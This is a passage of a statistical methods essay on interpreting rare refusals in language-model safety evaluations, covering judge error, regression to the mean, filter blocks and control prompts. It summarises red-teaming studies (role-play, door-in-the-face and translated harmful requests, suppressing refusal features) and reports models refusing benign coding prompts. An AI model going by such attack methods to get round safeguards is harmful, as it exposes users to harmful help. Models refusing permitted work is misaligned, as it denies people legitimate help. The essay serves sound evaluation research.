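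Real prompts differ, and a model refuses some of them every time. Let μ be the average refusal rate in a category and ρ, as before, the intra-cluster correlation between responses to the same prompt. The share of refusals expected to survive an unchanged rerun is

μ + ρ(1 − μ)

With no correlation this equals μ, as in the example above. If ρ were 0.5 in every row of the example grid, and the observed rates were the true ones, 97.5% of the weapons refusals would recur in an unchanged rerun, but only 52.5% of the professional advice refusals would. Regression to the mean is therefore worst in the cells with the fewest refusals. A role-play with no effect would then appear to remove almost half of the refusals in the professional advice row, and the evaluator might conclude that those safeguards were unusually fragile.

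The measured instability is large enough to matter. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 32% of his harmful prompts received more than one label across the 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. This instability was hard to see in the model's overall refusal rate of 83%. Some of it comes from the judge, since the figure was 27% with a second judge.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) has an example with very small counts. It concerns rejecting flawed problems rather than refusing requests, but the statistics are the same. On one set of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine in the first run and eight in a retest. The rate hardly changed, but the model gave the same verdict on only 11 problems, so it must have dropped four of its original rejections and added three new ones. By a conditional measure, 44% of the original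 rejections would have disappeared, although the retest only repeated the same test.

To estimate the effect of a role-play prompt, an evaluator can rerun the refused prompts both unchanged and in the role-play version, then compare the share of refusals that disappear in each. If 45% disappear in the unchanged rerun and 50% in the role-play version, the role-play probably had very little effect.

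Choosing a model for further study because it showed a large effect creates the same bias. Zhang and colleagues scanned five open models and continued with Qwen3-VL-8B, the one that reacted strongly to the blank image. They collected its data three separate times, and refusals rose by 32, 28 and 29 percentage points. Chance could have inflated the result that led them to select the model, but it is very unlikely to explain all three increases.

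### Screening for prompts that a model sometimes refuses

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, needed requests that a model refuses on some runs and answers on others, because only those can show a change in either direction. He began with 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks and sent each one once to six models. He counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models agreed, and he recorded blocks by a provider's filter separately. He then sent the refused prompts four more times, except those from the deliberately harmful benchmarks. He kept a prompt for a given model if the judges agreed on at least three of the four new responses and the responses they agreed on included both a refusal and a non-refusal.

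| Model | Refused in the first run | Sent four more times | Sometimes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 790 | 354 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,990 | 1,403 | 144 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1,029 | 568 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,599 | 1,025 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,344 | 774 | 105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 928 | 394 | 37 |

Screening more than 7,000 prompts left between 9 and 144 usable ones per model. With nine prompts and one run each, at least six must change in the same direction before McNemar's test can give a significant result. The number of usable prompts also depends heavily on how the screening treats disagreement between judges. Among the refused prompts with enough agreed labels, the share that GPT-5.6 sol only sometimes refused was 1.9% under Jordan's rule and ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% under other defensible rules. Jordan advises against using these shares to rank models.

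Jordan avoided bias from regression to the mean by running the baseline again as part of the experiment. The models complied with the selected prompts 42.3% of the time during screening but only 23.1% of the time in the new baseline. If he had reused the screening figure, a condition with no effect would have appeared to lower compliance by 19 percentage points.

Regression to the mean added refusals here but removed them in the earlier example, because its direction depends on the selection rule. The models almost always refused most of the prompts that Jordan screened, but some of these prompts passed the screening because one of four answers was unusual. On later runs, the models refused them again.

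Jordan also dropped a biased analysis that covered only prompts the model had refused in a single baseline run. This selection set baseline compliance to zero, so any later answer would have counted as a success. He estimates that chance alone would have produced a result of about 36%.

For his main experiment, Jordan used 60 new questions, each asking for a critical opinion about a type of institution. He selected them because Claude Opus 5 had refused each at least once in four attempts. He again remeasured the baseline, with ten runs per question on each of nine models. Some of the questions were unsuitable for other models. GPT-5.6 sol answered 26 of the 60 in every baseline run, so its refusal rate on those questions could not fall. The questions also belong to one narrow family, and Jordan limits his conclusions to it.

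Repeating the runs didn't remove the lower limit on p either. Claude Opus 4.8 complied in 22 of its 600 baseline runs (3.7%) and never complied when a harmless question came first. But all 22 compliant responses came from four of the 60 questions. Jordan used a different exact test, based on the average change for each question, and its lowest possible p for four questions is also 0.125.

### Describing a small number of refusals

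Breaking refusals down by type leaves even fewer in each category. *VISTA* does this only for the two models in its audit that refused often. Averaged over the five demographic groups in the pictures, Qwen2-VL gave safety disclaimers in 21.6% of its responses, explicitly declined in 10.4% and left 8.3% blank. Most of Phi-3.5-Vision's refusals were explicit declines, which made up 37.2% of its responses.

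Each group in the audit has 1,000 responses, from ten pictures, ten questions and ten samples of each combination. The highest refusal rate among the other four models, 2.2%, is therefore about 22 refusals. If half of those were explicit declines, the Wilson interval for that share would run from 31% to 69%, which would be enough for a rough description only if the refusals were independent. They aren't, because each combination of picture and question was sampled ten times, and as few as three combinations could have produced all 22. It was therefore reasonable not to break the refusals down by group.

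The case is weaker for a breakdown of all five groups together, which is how the audit presents the other two models. The published rates imply about 87 refusals for LLaVA-NeXT and about 20 for InternVL2. LLaVA-NeXT's refusals may have been enough to describe, depending on how many different pictures and questions they came from, while InternVL2's probably weren't, but a cut-off based on the refusal rate treats both models the same way.

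The omission also limits the conclusion. The audit suggests that the refusals reflect safety policies, because the two models mostly give disclaimers or explicit declines, but both of these models refuse often. The rare refusals of the other four could be of the same kind or could mostly be blank responses caused by technical faults.

### Studying only the categories with many refusals

Another way to handle categories with few refusals is to leave them out. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, when they refuse. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Yeo and colleagues kept only seven of the 11 harm categories in their dataset, those in which the model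 refused more than 80% of requests.

For each of the seven categories, they searched for the features that contribute most to refusal. Some features appeared in all seven categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), while others were specific to certain kinds of harm. They then suppressed each set and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer. Suppressing the shared features led to harmful answers much more often than suppressing the specific ones, even those specific to the category being tested. They conclude that the shared features are closely tied to refusal itself, while the specific ones mostly represent harmful concepts that trigger it.

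The selection makes sense for this experiment because the researchers can find the features that cause refusals only by removing refusals, and a category in which the model already complies has few to remove. But the conclusion applies only to categories that the model reliably refuses. The "shared" features are shared by those seven categories, and including the other four might have shortened the list. Readers also can't treat averages over the seven as averages over all 11.

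More importantly, the models' safeguards were weaker in the four omitted categories. The models may not have recognised those requests as harmful, or they may have recognised the harm and still not refused. Yeo and colleagues suggest that understanding the link between harm and refusal could help explain why models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests. Requiring an 80% refusal rate excludes many of the best examples of that failure.

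### Denominators that differ between categories

A conditional measure can mislead even when there are plenty of refusals, because its denominator may differ between categories. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark with 538 risky queries and 8,877 disguised versions of them. They label each response safe, unsafe or disputed. Within each category, they report the share of safe responses that contain a refusal phrase, excluding any that reveal risky content or give practical help with harm.

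For Qwen3.5, this share is 77.7% for sexual and vulgar content, 70.7% for violence and terrorism, and 70.2% for illegal activities. The same model's benchmark-wide figure is 53.2%, but its denominator also includes unsafe responses, and Yang and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two. Since 88.9% of Qwen3.5's responses were safe, dividing 53.2% by 88.9% gives about 60%, which is on nearly the same basis as the category shares. The different denominator therefore accounts for about seven points of the apparent gap.

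The category shares also have different denominators, because the number of safe responses varies by category. Suppose a model gives 50 refusals, 40 safe answers and 10 unsafe answers in one category. Its conditional refusal share is 50/90, or 56%. If 20 of the safe answers became unsafe, the share would rise to 50/70, or 71%. The model would look more cautious, even though it refused no more often and gave three times as many unsafe answers.

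Ratios between two rates have a similar weakness when the baseline is low. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 gave unsafe responses to 0.93% of the original queries and 11.68% of the disguised ones, a ratio of 12.6. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on both sets, with 3.35% and 24.87%, but its ratio is only 7.4. Qwen3.5's baseline is about five unsafe responses, and one more would lower its ratio to about 10.5. Yang and colleagues recommend caution with these ratios and treat the difference in percentage points as the more direct summary. That difference is 10.75 points for Qwen3.5 and 21.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which matches the order of their unsafe rates.

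## Checking whether the low count is real

The calculations so far depend on the refusal counts being correct. But a judge may mislabel responses, the prompts may not contain anything the model should refuse, or a filter may stop a request before it reaches the model. Any of these can produce two refusals in 40, or none, however strong the model's safeguards are. Checking the judge should come first because it takes the least work, as the evaluator only has to reread existing responses. Testing the model on prompts it should certainly refuse can come last because it requires new responses.

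### How a good judge can double a rare refusal rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity is the share of non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals.

Suppose a model refuses 1% of 10,000 prompts, and the judge has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The judge flags 95 of the 100 true refusals. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 other responses, so it reports 194 refusals, a rate of 1.94%. That is almost twice the true rate, and 51% of the flagged responses are not refusals. If the model refused half of the prompts, the same judge would report a rate of 48%, and only 1% of the flagged responses would not be refusals.

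An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Let π be the true refusal rate, q the observed rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The observed rate combines the true refusals that the judge catches with the other responses that it flags by mistake:

q = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives

π = ( q + Sp − 1 ) / ( Se + Sp − 1 )

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (0.0194 − 0.01)/0.94 = 1%, the true rate.

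The correction depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 100%, the same observed rate would give a true rate of 2.04%, and with 98% it would give an impossible −0.06%. An error of one percentage point in the specificity can double the estimate or reduce it to zero or below. Sensitivity matters much less, since any value from 85% to 100% gives a true rate between 0.95% and 1.12%.

Specificity is also hard to measure this precisely. If an evaluator checks 100 non-refusals and the judge labelled all of them correctly, the judge's false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%, nearly twice the observed refusal rate.

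For a small cell, it is better to read every flagged response. The professional advice row of the example grid has two. With a specificity of 95%, the judge would wrongly flag about two of 38 ordinary answers as refusals, so both could be mistakes, but a person can check them in a few minutes.

Missed refusals are harder to find because they are mixed in with all the unflagged responses. A person can read every response in a small cell of 40. But if a cell has 3,600 responses with no flagged refusals, and a person reads 300 at random and finds no refusals, the judge could still have missed about 36 in the whole cell.

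### What hand checks have found

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals affect tests for bias. They asked three small open models how they would feel about situations such as working with or renting a room to people who differed in nationality and mental health history. A simple rule flagged a response as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters. The rule flagged 67 of 360 responses, and a hand audit confirmed 63 of them.

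A rule that is right 94% of the time still needs an audit, because it can be wrong about every refusal it flags in a model that rarely refuses. All 63 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1, which refused about half of its 120 prompts. Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged response each, and both were long answers that happened to contain one of the phrases. One false refusal in 120 responses is a false-positive rate of 0.8%, close to the 1% in the example above.

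The rule also missed real refusals. In a second set of 360 responses, its original version found 71 refusals instead of 91, because 20 of Llama's refusals had a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the rule matched only a straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans. Missing them lowered the ratio of Llama's refusal rate for North Koreans to its rate for Americans from 1.76 to 1.15.

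Phrase matching can also overcount refusals for one model and undercount them for another, so no single correction would fix both. When Jordan compared it with his two judge models, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% instead of 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because Opus 5 declines more conversationally.

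Judge models also make mistakes, sometimes serious ones. In a follow-up to their biology benchmark, Weidener and colleagues tested five models under different system prompts and replaced two of their three judges because the originals were unavailable. One of the new judges labelled 58% of the responses "non-responsive", although many were long technical answers. The other two judges used that label for 17% and 11%. With non-responsive outputs counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93% of requests with no system prompt and 77% when told to refuse if in doubt. Without them, the rates were 15% and 31%, so the instruction had increased refusals rather than reduced them.

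The same label probably explains an odd result in the main benchmark. In the results tables, DeepSeek R1 refuses about two of 705 requests. Yet Weidener and colleagues also report that its refusals cluster in one type of task, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is impossible with two refusals. Its refusal rate on benign prompts is also 11.9% in one passage but 0.4% in the table. The clustering analysis must have used a wider definition of refusal, probably one that includes non-responsive outputs, so the cluster may consist of failures to answer rather than refusals. The paper defines "strict refusal" in three ways. The rates below come from its results tables, which count direct and indirect refusals.

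Different models may also be scored by different judges. Weidener and colleagues have since added models to their online leaderboard with two of the three judges replaced, and they warn readers about comparing results across panels. MiniMax M2.7 refused 9% of requests under the old panel, and MiniMax M3 refused 22% under the new one. Running the new judges on M2.7's stored responses would show how much of the increase came from changing the judges.

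### Agreement between judges when refusals are rare

Evaluators often support their labels by reporting how well two judges agree. Raw agreement is uninformative when refusals are rare, because two judges that never flag anything agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = ( A − C ) / ( 1 − C )

A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its labels at random while keeping the same overall share of refusals.

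Suppose two judges each flag 2 of 100 responses, and only one response is flagged by both. They disagree on two responses, so their observed agreement is 98%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, which researchers usually describe as moderate agreement. If the judges had each flagged 50 responses and shared 49, they would also have disagreed on two, but kappa would be 0.96.

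The low kappa is fair in one sense, since each judge confirmed only half of the other's refusals. But it rests on very little data. When each judge flags two responses, kappa can only be −0.02, 0.49 or 1, depending on whether they have none, one or both in common. If one judge flags nothing and the other flags something, kappa is zero, and if neither flags anything, it is undefined. For a cell with few refusals, it is more useful to publish how many responses both judges flagged, how many only one flagged, and how many neither flagged.

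In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues translated parts of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and tested four models on them. Two judge models labelled each response for refusal and, separately, for whether it gave useful harmful help. In GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 responses, one judge found 5 cases of such help and the other found 19, with only one case in common. The judges agreed on 99.2% of the responses, but kappa was 0.081.

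Their agreement on refusals was much better, at about 98% with a kappa of 0.95 for both of the study's main models. Zhou and colleagues also had two people label 185 responses for refusal and harmful help, and resolved the few disagreements. The main judge matched the human refusal labels on 182 responses (kappa 0.92) and the second judge on 183 (kappa 0.95). On harmful help, the main judge matched the human labels on 178 (kappa 0.780) and the second judge on 177 (kappa 0.755).

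An evaluator could not rely on those refusal figures in a cell with few refusals. The models in the study refused most requests, so the human-labelled sample had 164 refusals and only 21 other responses. The main judge labelled 20 of those 21 correctly, a specificity of 95%, with a Wilson interval from 77% to 99%. If its specificity is 95%, the judge would label 5.7% of responses as refusals in a cell where the true rate was 1%. Five in six of those labels would be wrong, and the judge's kappa against human labels would fall from 0.92 to 0.28. The audit was suitable for that study, but a grid that includes cells with few refusals needs an audit sample drawn from those cells.

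Arawjo argues that researchers should never run statistical tests directly on a judge's labels, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In his simulations, some risk of false findings remained even when kappa on yes-or-no labels was high. He recommends prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over all responses and corrects it using the judge's average error on a smaller sample that people have labelled.

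Correcting the judge's count with human labels is sound, but the correction is noisy when refusals are rare. Suppose the judge flags 2% of 4,000 responses, and people label 100 of the 4,000 at random. If they find one response that the judge wrongly flagged, the basic correction lowers the estimate from 2% to 1%, and if they find none, it stays at 2%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but if the true refusal rate is 1%, a random sample of 15 responses has an 86% chance of containing no refusals.

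### Whether the prompts ask for anything to refuse

If the labels are correct, the next step is to read the prompts. In the Kazakh test by Zaghouani and colleagues, GPT-4o refused least often in the family category, with 5 refusals in 91 prompts. Education and racist content came next with 8 each. They partly attribute the low rates for family and education to prompts that ask for help, which a model should usually answer. They attribute the rate for racist content, which was the same as for education, to weaker guardrails.

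The example prompts that Zaghouani and colleagues publish cast some doubt on the second explanation. The family example asks whether constant shouting at home is normal, and the education example asks how to stop shaking before an exam. Zaghouani and colleagues list racist content, vulgar language and sexual content as having weak guardrails, but the examples for those categories are just as innocent. They ask whether it is racist to tell someone to go back to their country, what rude speech means, and when breasts stop growing. Neither one example per category nor eight refusals in 91 is enough to settle the matter, so someone has to read the other prompts.

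Some of the higher rates in that test may also be misleading, because the keyword detector counted safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals. GPT-4o's rates of 50.5% for health and 47.3% for self-harm may therefore include many good answers that recommended a doctor or a helpline. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may also miss polite or idiomatic refusals in Kazakh.

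One check is to have two people who haven't seen the results use the written policy to mark which prompts the model should refuse. If they marked five of the 91 family prompts, GPT-4o's five refusals could include all or none of those five, and the category's refusal rate would be the same either way.

Category labels need the same check, especially when they come from an earlier dataset. Zhou and colleagues took their requests from a pool that already had four category labels. Of the 79 sampled requests labelled "physical harm", 44 were about copyright, so a refusal rate for that category would have mostly measured how the models treat copyright. Zhou and colleagues noticed this and used the original datasets' categories instead.

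They also used a judge model to check that each translated request kept its original meaning. This check removed every copyright request from the final set. For 24 of those requests, the judge model marked the English version as having lost its original intent, although it was identical to the original. Evaluators who automate prompt review should therefore read a sample of the rejected prompts.

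### Refusals that never reach the judge

The count can also be too low if the evaluator includes only refusals written by the model and leaves out blocks by separate filters. Commercial providers often run a classifier that blocks some requests before or during the model's response, and some run another filter on the finished text.

Jordan identified these blocks from the error codes and stop reasons that providers return with each response. In his screening, Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals and the provider's classifier blocked another 794 requests, so slightly more than half of what a user would experience as refusals came from the classifier. The benchmarks classed 517 of the blocked prompts as benign. Blocks were much less common for the other models, with 146 for GPT-5.6 sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

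The effect on individual benchmarks was large. These are Jordan's figures for Opus 5:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Blocked by the provider | Refused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, benign prompts that look harmful | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| PHTest, controversial prompts | 1,149 | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful prompts | 191 | 34.6% | 59.7% |

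On HarmBench, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of written refusals of the six models, so a grid based on written refusals alone would make it look the most permissive. Including the requests blocked by the provider raises its rate to 94.3%. On the safe XSTest prompts, the model wrote one refusal and the provider blocked three requests.

The right number depends on the question. A user cares whether the request was answered, so both should count. Someone studying how a role-play or an earlier turn in the conversation affects refusals needs the written refusals because, as Jordan points out, the conversation can affect only those. In either case, the evaluator should record the two separately.

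The evaluator's software can also lose refusals. Many scripts drop blank, very short or failed responses before scoring, and some of those may be refusals or blocks. Zhou and colleagues treated blank responses as missing data. They found that counting ten blanks as non-refusals would have inflated their main differences in refusal rates, about five percentage points, by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Evaluators can detect dropped responses by comparing the number of prompts sent with the number of responses judged. If a cell has 40 prompts but 31 judged responses, the nine missing ones could all be refusals.

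Kashif and colleagues argue more broadly that this kind of filtering can hide differences between groups in bias tests, which often discard refusals because they contain little text to score. In their first dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Discarding the refusals removed that difference from the data before scoring.

When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back, none of their seven scoring tools identified the difference in refusal rates between groups. One word list scored polite refusals as clean, which made the model look less biased by lowering the North Korean scores from 2.16 to 1.95 times the American ones. Another word list seemed to detect the problem, but only because it contained "can", which the software had extracted from "can't". Each tool scored one response at a time, so none could compare how often the model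 refused each group. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias scores.

This argument is convincing for any audit that filters before scoring, but the study doesn't show how common such differences are. All the refusals came from one small model, and its refusals about North Koreans may have stemmed more from sanctions than from prejudice, as Kashif and colleagues acknowledge.

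### Testing with prompts that the model should refuse

Even if the judge is accurate, the prompts are on target and nothing has blocked them, the model may refuse rarely either because its developer chose to allow such requests or because it has no working safeguard in that area. A positive control, which is a set of prompts that any model with working safeguards should refuse, helps distinguish between these explanations.

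Weidener and colleagues built a set of 15 control prompts for RefusalBench. The main benchmark has 141 prompts, all framed as legitimate research, in 47 sets of three. Each set describes the same protein-design task with a benign, a borderline and a higher-risk ("dual-use") biological target. The control prompts openly ask for practical help with causing harm and have no defensive or medical purpose. The researchers do not publish the text of these controls. They sent each prompt five times to 19 models, and expected a well-aligned model to refuse the controls at least 95% of the time.

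Four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 each refused all 75 times. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once. The table compares some of the models' control results with their refusal rates in the main benchmark.

| Model | Control refusals, of 75 | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 75 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 3.8% | 17.0% |
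| Nemotron 3 Super | 67 | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| GLM-5 | 55 | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 4.3% | 42.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 7 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Weidener and colleagues sort the models into three tiers. Tier A has the eight models that refused at least 95% of the time, Tier B has the seven that refused between 9% and 73%, and Tier C has the three that refused about 1%. Nemotron, at 89%, falls between the first two tiers, but some tables list it under A, so the counts are safer to use than the tier letters.

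Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 both had low refusal rates in the main benchmark, but the control suggests different reasons. Gemini refused 72 of the 75 control requests, so it has a working safeguard in this area and the test can detect it. Its 17% refusal rate on dual-use prompts probably reflects which requests Google chose to have it refuse. That rate understates its caution, because 64% of its dual-use responses gave only partial help, with caveats. Mistral answered 74 of the 75 control requests, so its low refusal rate elsewhere can't be attributed to a careful judgment that those requests were acceptable.

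Results for the Tier B models are harder to interpret. GLM-5 refused most of the control requests and Amazon Nova Pro refused few, but both have a safeguard that works only some of the time. A low refusal rate on other requests could come from a permissive policy, an unreliable safeguard or both.

A model that fails the control could be refusing in a way the test doesn't detect. Telling the model to refuse is one way to check. In the follow-up on system prompts, Weidener and colleagues used 36 prompts from the main benchmark. Without a system prompt, Nova Pro and Mistral refused none of them. When the system prompt told them to decline anything that might contribute to biological harm, Nova Pro refused 86.7% of the time and Mistral 35.6%. Both models can therefore refuse in a form that judges recognise, but they rarely do by default.

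GPT-5.4 Mini's results show the risk of relying on the control alone. The model refused 42% of the dual-use research prompts but only 11% of the openly harmful ones, the reverse of what one would expect. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as evidence that recognising obvious danger and distinguishing between similar research requests are separate abilities. The scoring may also have contributed, because a panel of three judge models scored the main benchmark and a phrase matcher scored the control. When Weidener and colleagues compared the two methods on 150 responses, the matcher missed four hedged refusals and made no other errors. GPT-5.4 Mini refused indirectly more often than any other model, on 15% of dual-use prompts. It refused another 27% directly, so indirect refusals don't explain the whole gap, and someone should read the 67 responses that the matcher counted as answers.

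The four Claude models' perfect scores also need a qualification, because all 300 of their control refusals were blocks by a content filter, which the researchers recorded as refusals without checking any text. A user of Anthropic's service would not have received an answer, but the blocks don't show what the models would have written or whether the phrase matcher would have recognised it.

### How to choose the controls

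A positive control can be small because the expected refusal rate is high. If a safeguard works 95% of the time, the chance that a model will answer all five of five different control prompts is about one in three million, so five prompts are enough to detect a missing safeguard. Measuring how reliably a safeguard works takes many more, and even RefusalBench's 15 prompts are too few to establish a rate of 95%.

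The control prompts need checking too. If every model answered one of them, the problem would probably be the prompt. In RefusalBench, the refusal rate for each control prompt across the 19 models was between 49% and 70%, while the rates for individual models ranged from 1% to 100%. The differences in refusal rates therefore come mostly from the models.

A control tests a model's safeguards only for the control's own subject. In the example grid, the 38 weapons refusals show that the judge can recognise this model's refusals, but they don't show whether the model has any safeguard for professional advice. That row needs its own control prompts, which may be hard to write. Developers disagree about legal advice, so there may be no request that every model with working safeguards should refuse. If there isn't one, the evaluator can only compare the results with the developer's published policy.

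A negative control is a set of prompts that the model should answer. If people agree that the prompts are harmless and the model answers them, any refusals the judge flags are mistakes, and the share of prompts flagged is a direct estimate of its false-positive rate. Weidener and colleagues chose 15 prompts about writing analysis code for this purpose and expected almost no refusals. But GPT-5.5 refused these prompts 97% of the time, compared with 57% for prompts about predicting protein structures. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused the coding prompts 47% to 48% of the time.

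The group did not work as a negative control for these models, partly because a third of its prompts concern dual-use targets and the Claude models refused all of those prompts. A negative control needs prompts that nobody has a reason to refuse, and some providers evidently disagree with the benchmark designers that writing code about such targets is harmless.

### What each finding means

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same cell. For example, a provider may block some requests while the judge misses some of the refusals the model writes.

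| What the checks find | What the low count means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are accurate, the prompts are on target, nothing blocked them, and the model refuses the control prompts | Permissive by policy | Gemini 3.1 Pro on dual-use biology |
| The same, except that the model answers the control prompts and refuses only when told to | Safeguard absent by default | Mistral Large 3 on biology |
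| Reviewers who haven't seen the results find few prompts that the model should refuse | Prompts off target | Family questions in Kazakh |
| Error codes, stop reasons or missing responses show that a filter stopped the requests | Blocked upstream | Claude Opus 5 on controversial prompts |
| Reading the responses turns up false or missed refusals, or the rate changes greatly with the judge | Judge at fault | Llama 3.1's refusals with a curly apostrophe |

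## Setting the rule for an unscorable cell

Evaluators have no agreed minimum number of refusals for a cell, and recent guidance on testing AI doesn't appear to provide one. The newest international guide is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and use power analysis, which calculates how many test items they need to detect an effect of a given size, but it doesn't cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results. In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, announced a broader, voluntary draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covering how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results.

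Individual studies therefore set their own limits. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a study of how assigned personalities affect bias in language models, reports a ratio whose denominator is the change achieved in a personality trait. It gives no ratio if that change was 0.05 standard deviations or less, because dividing by a number near zero makes the result unstable. The paper identifies the one case that fell below the limit, with a change of 0.008, and explains the exclusion.

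Government statisticians have faced the same problem for much longer. A health survey may have thousands of respondents but only a few in one age group with one condition, and the agency has to decide whether to publish a percentage for that group.

### The federal rule for percentages

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) adopted its current rule for percentages in 2017. As Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, explain, many of the agency's reports have no room for confidence intervals and contain too many numbers for anyone to review each one. The agency needed a rule that a computer could apply. To suppress an estimate means to leave it out of the table and mark the gap. The steps are:

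1. Suppress the estimate if it rests on fewer than 30 observations, or if the effective sample size is below 30.
2. Calculate the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval and subtract the lower limit from the upper one to get its width. Suppress the estimate if the width is 30 percentage points or more.
3. If the width is 5 points or less, show the estimate, unless the event never happened or happened every time. In those cases, send it to a statistical reviewer.
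4. If the width is between 5 and 30 points, divide it by the estimate to get the relative width. Suppress the estimate if this is more than 130%, and show it otherwise.

(There is also a check for surveys with complex sampling designs, which a simple refusal grid doesn't need.)

The rule uses both kinds of width because relative width alone is too strict for small percentages. Parker and colleagues give an example from a survey of fathers with young children. Among 587 fathers aged 35 to 44, one said he had not played with his children in the past four weeks, an estimated 0.04% after weighting. The relative width is 1,893%, but the agency would show the figure because the interval is only 0.7 percentage points wide. Among 212 fathers aged 15 to 24, seven had played with their children once a week or less, an estimated 4%. Although this figure is based on seven times as many events, the agency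 would suppress it because the interval is 10 percentage points wide and the relative width is 253%.

### Applying it to the example grid

All six cells in the example grid have 40 prompts, so they pass the first step.

| Category | Refusals | 95% interval | Width (points) | Relative width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 38 of 40 | 83.1% to 99.4% | 16.3 | 17% | Show |
| Computer intrusion | 36 of 40 | 76.3% to 97.2% | 20.9 | 23% | Show |
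| Hate speech | 34 of 40 | 70.2% to 94.3% | 24.1 | 28% | Show |
| Self-harm instructions | 30 of 40 | 58.8% to 87.3% | 28.5 | 38% | Show |
| Regulated professional advice | 2 of 40 | 0.6% to 16.9% | 16.3 | 326% | Suppress |
| Political persuasion | 0 of 40 | 0% to 8.8% | 8.8 | Undefined | Unclear |

The rule doesn't properly handle the political persuasion cell, which has no refusals in 40 prompts. A cell with no refusals goes to a reviewer if its interval is at most 5 points wide, which requires at least 72 prompts. Because this cell has too few, the rule next checks its relative width, which can't be calculated because it requires dividing by a refusal rate of zero. A program that treats the result as infinite would suppress the cell.

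The weapons and professional advice cells have intervals of the same width, but the rule shows the first and suppresses the second because it divides that width by 95% for weapons and by 5% for professional advice. If the table listed the share of requests that the model answered, professional advice would read 95% and pass, while weapons would read 5% and fail. Parker and colleagues address this problem by showing the figure that passes, with a footnote saying that its complement (100% minus the figure) may be unreliable. According to *Statistical reliability of estimates*, a page from CDC, the agency's parent body, published tables mark these figures with two asterisks and suppressed figures with one.

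A footnote isn't enough for a refusal grid. The 5% of weapons requests that the model answered may be the most important number in that row, while the 5% of professional advice requests that it refused may matter little to a safety team, and the rule discounts it too. Whether a reader sees the result shouldn't depend on which percentage an evaluator prints.

The rule also suppresses some results even when refusals are common. If the model refused 20 of 40 prompts, the interval would run from 34% to 66%, which is slightly too wide to pass. A cell with a refusal rate near 50% needs about 50 prompts to pass. With 40 prompts, any count from one to eight refusals would fail on relative width.

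This rule would make many cells in published refusal grids unscorable. Every SORRY-Bench category has ten prompts and every XSTest type has 25, so none would pass the first step. The Kazakh test has 91 prompts per category, but its three lowest categories would still fail. One has 5 refusals, for a relative width of about 190%, and the other two have 8 each, for about 145%.

### Two refusals in 500

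Suppose the professional advice category had 500 prompts and the model refused two of them. The refusal rate is 0.4%, and the interval runs from 0.05% to 1.4%. Its relative width is nearly 350%, larger than for 2 in 40. But the interval is only 1.4 percentage points wide, so the agency would show the rate without calculating the relative width.

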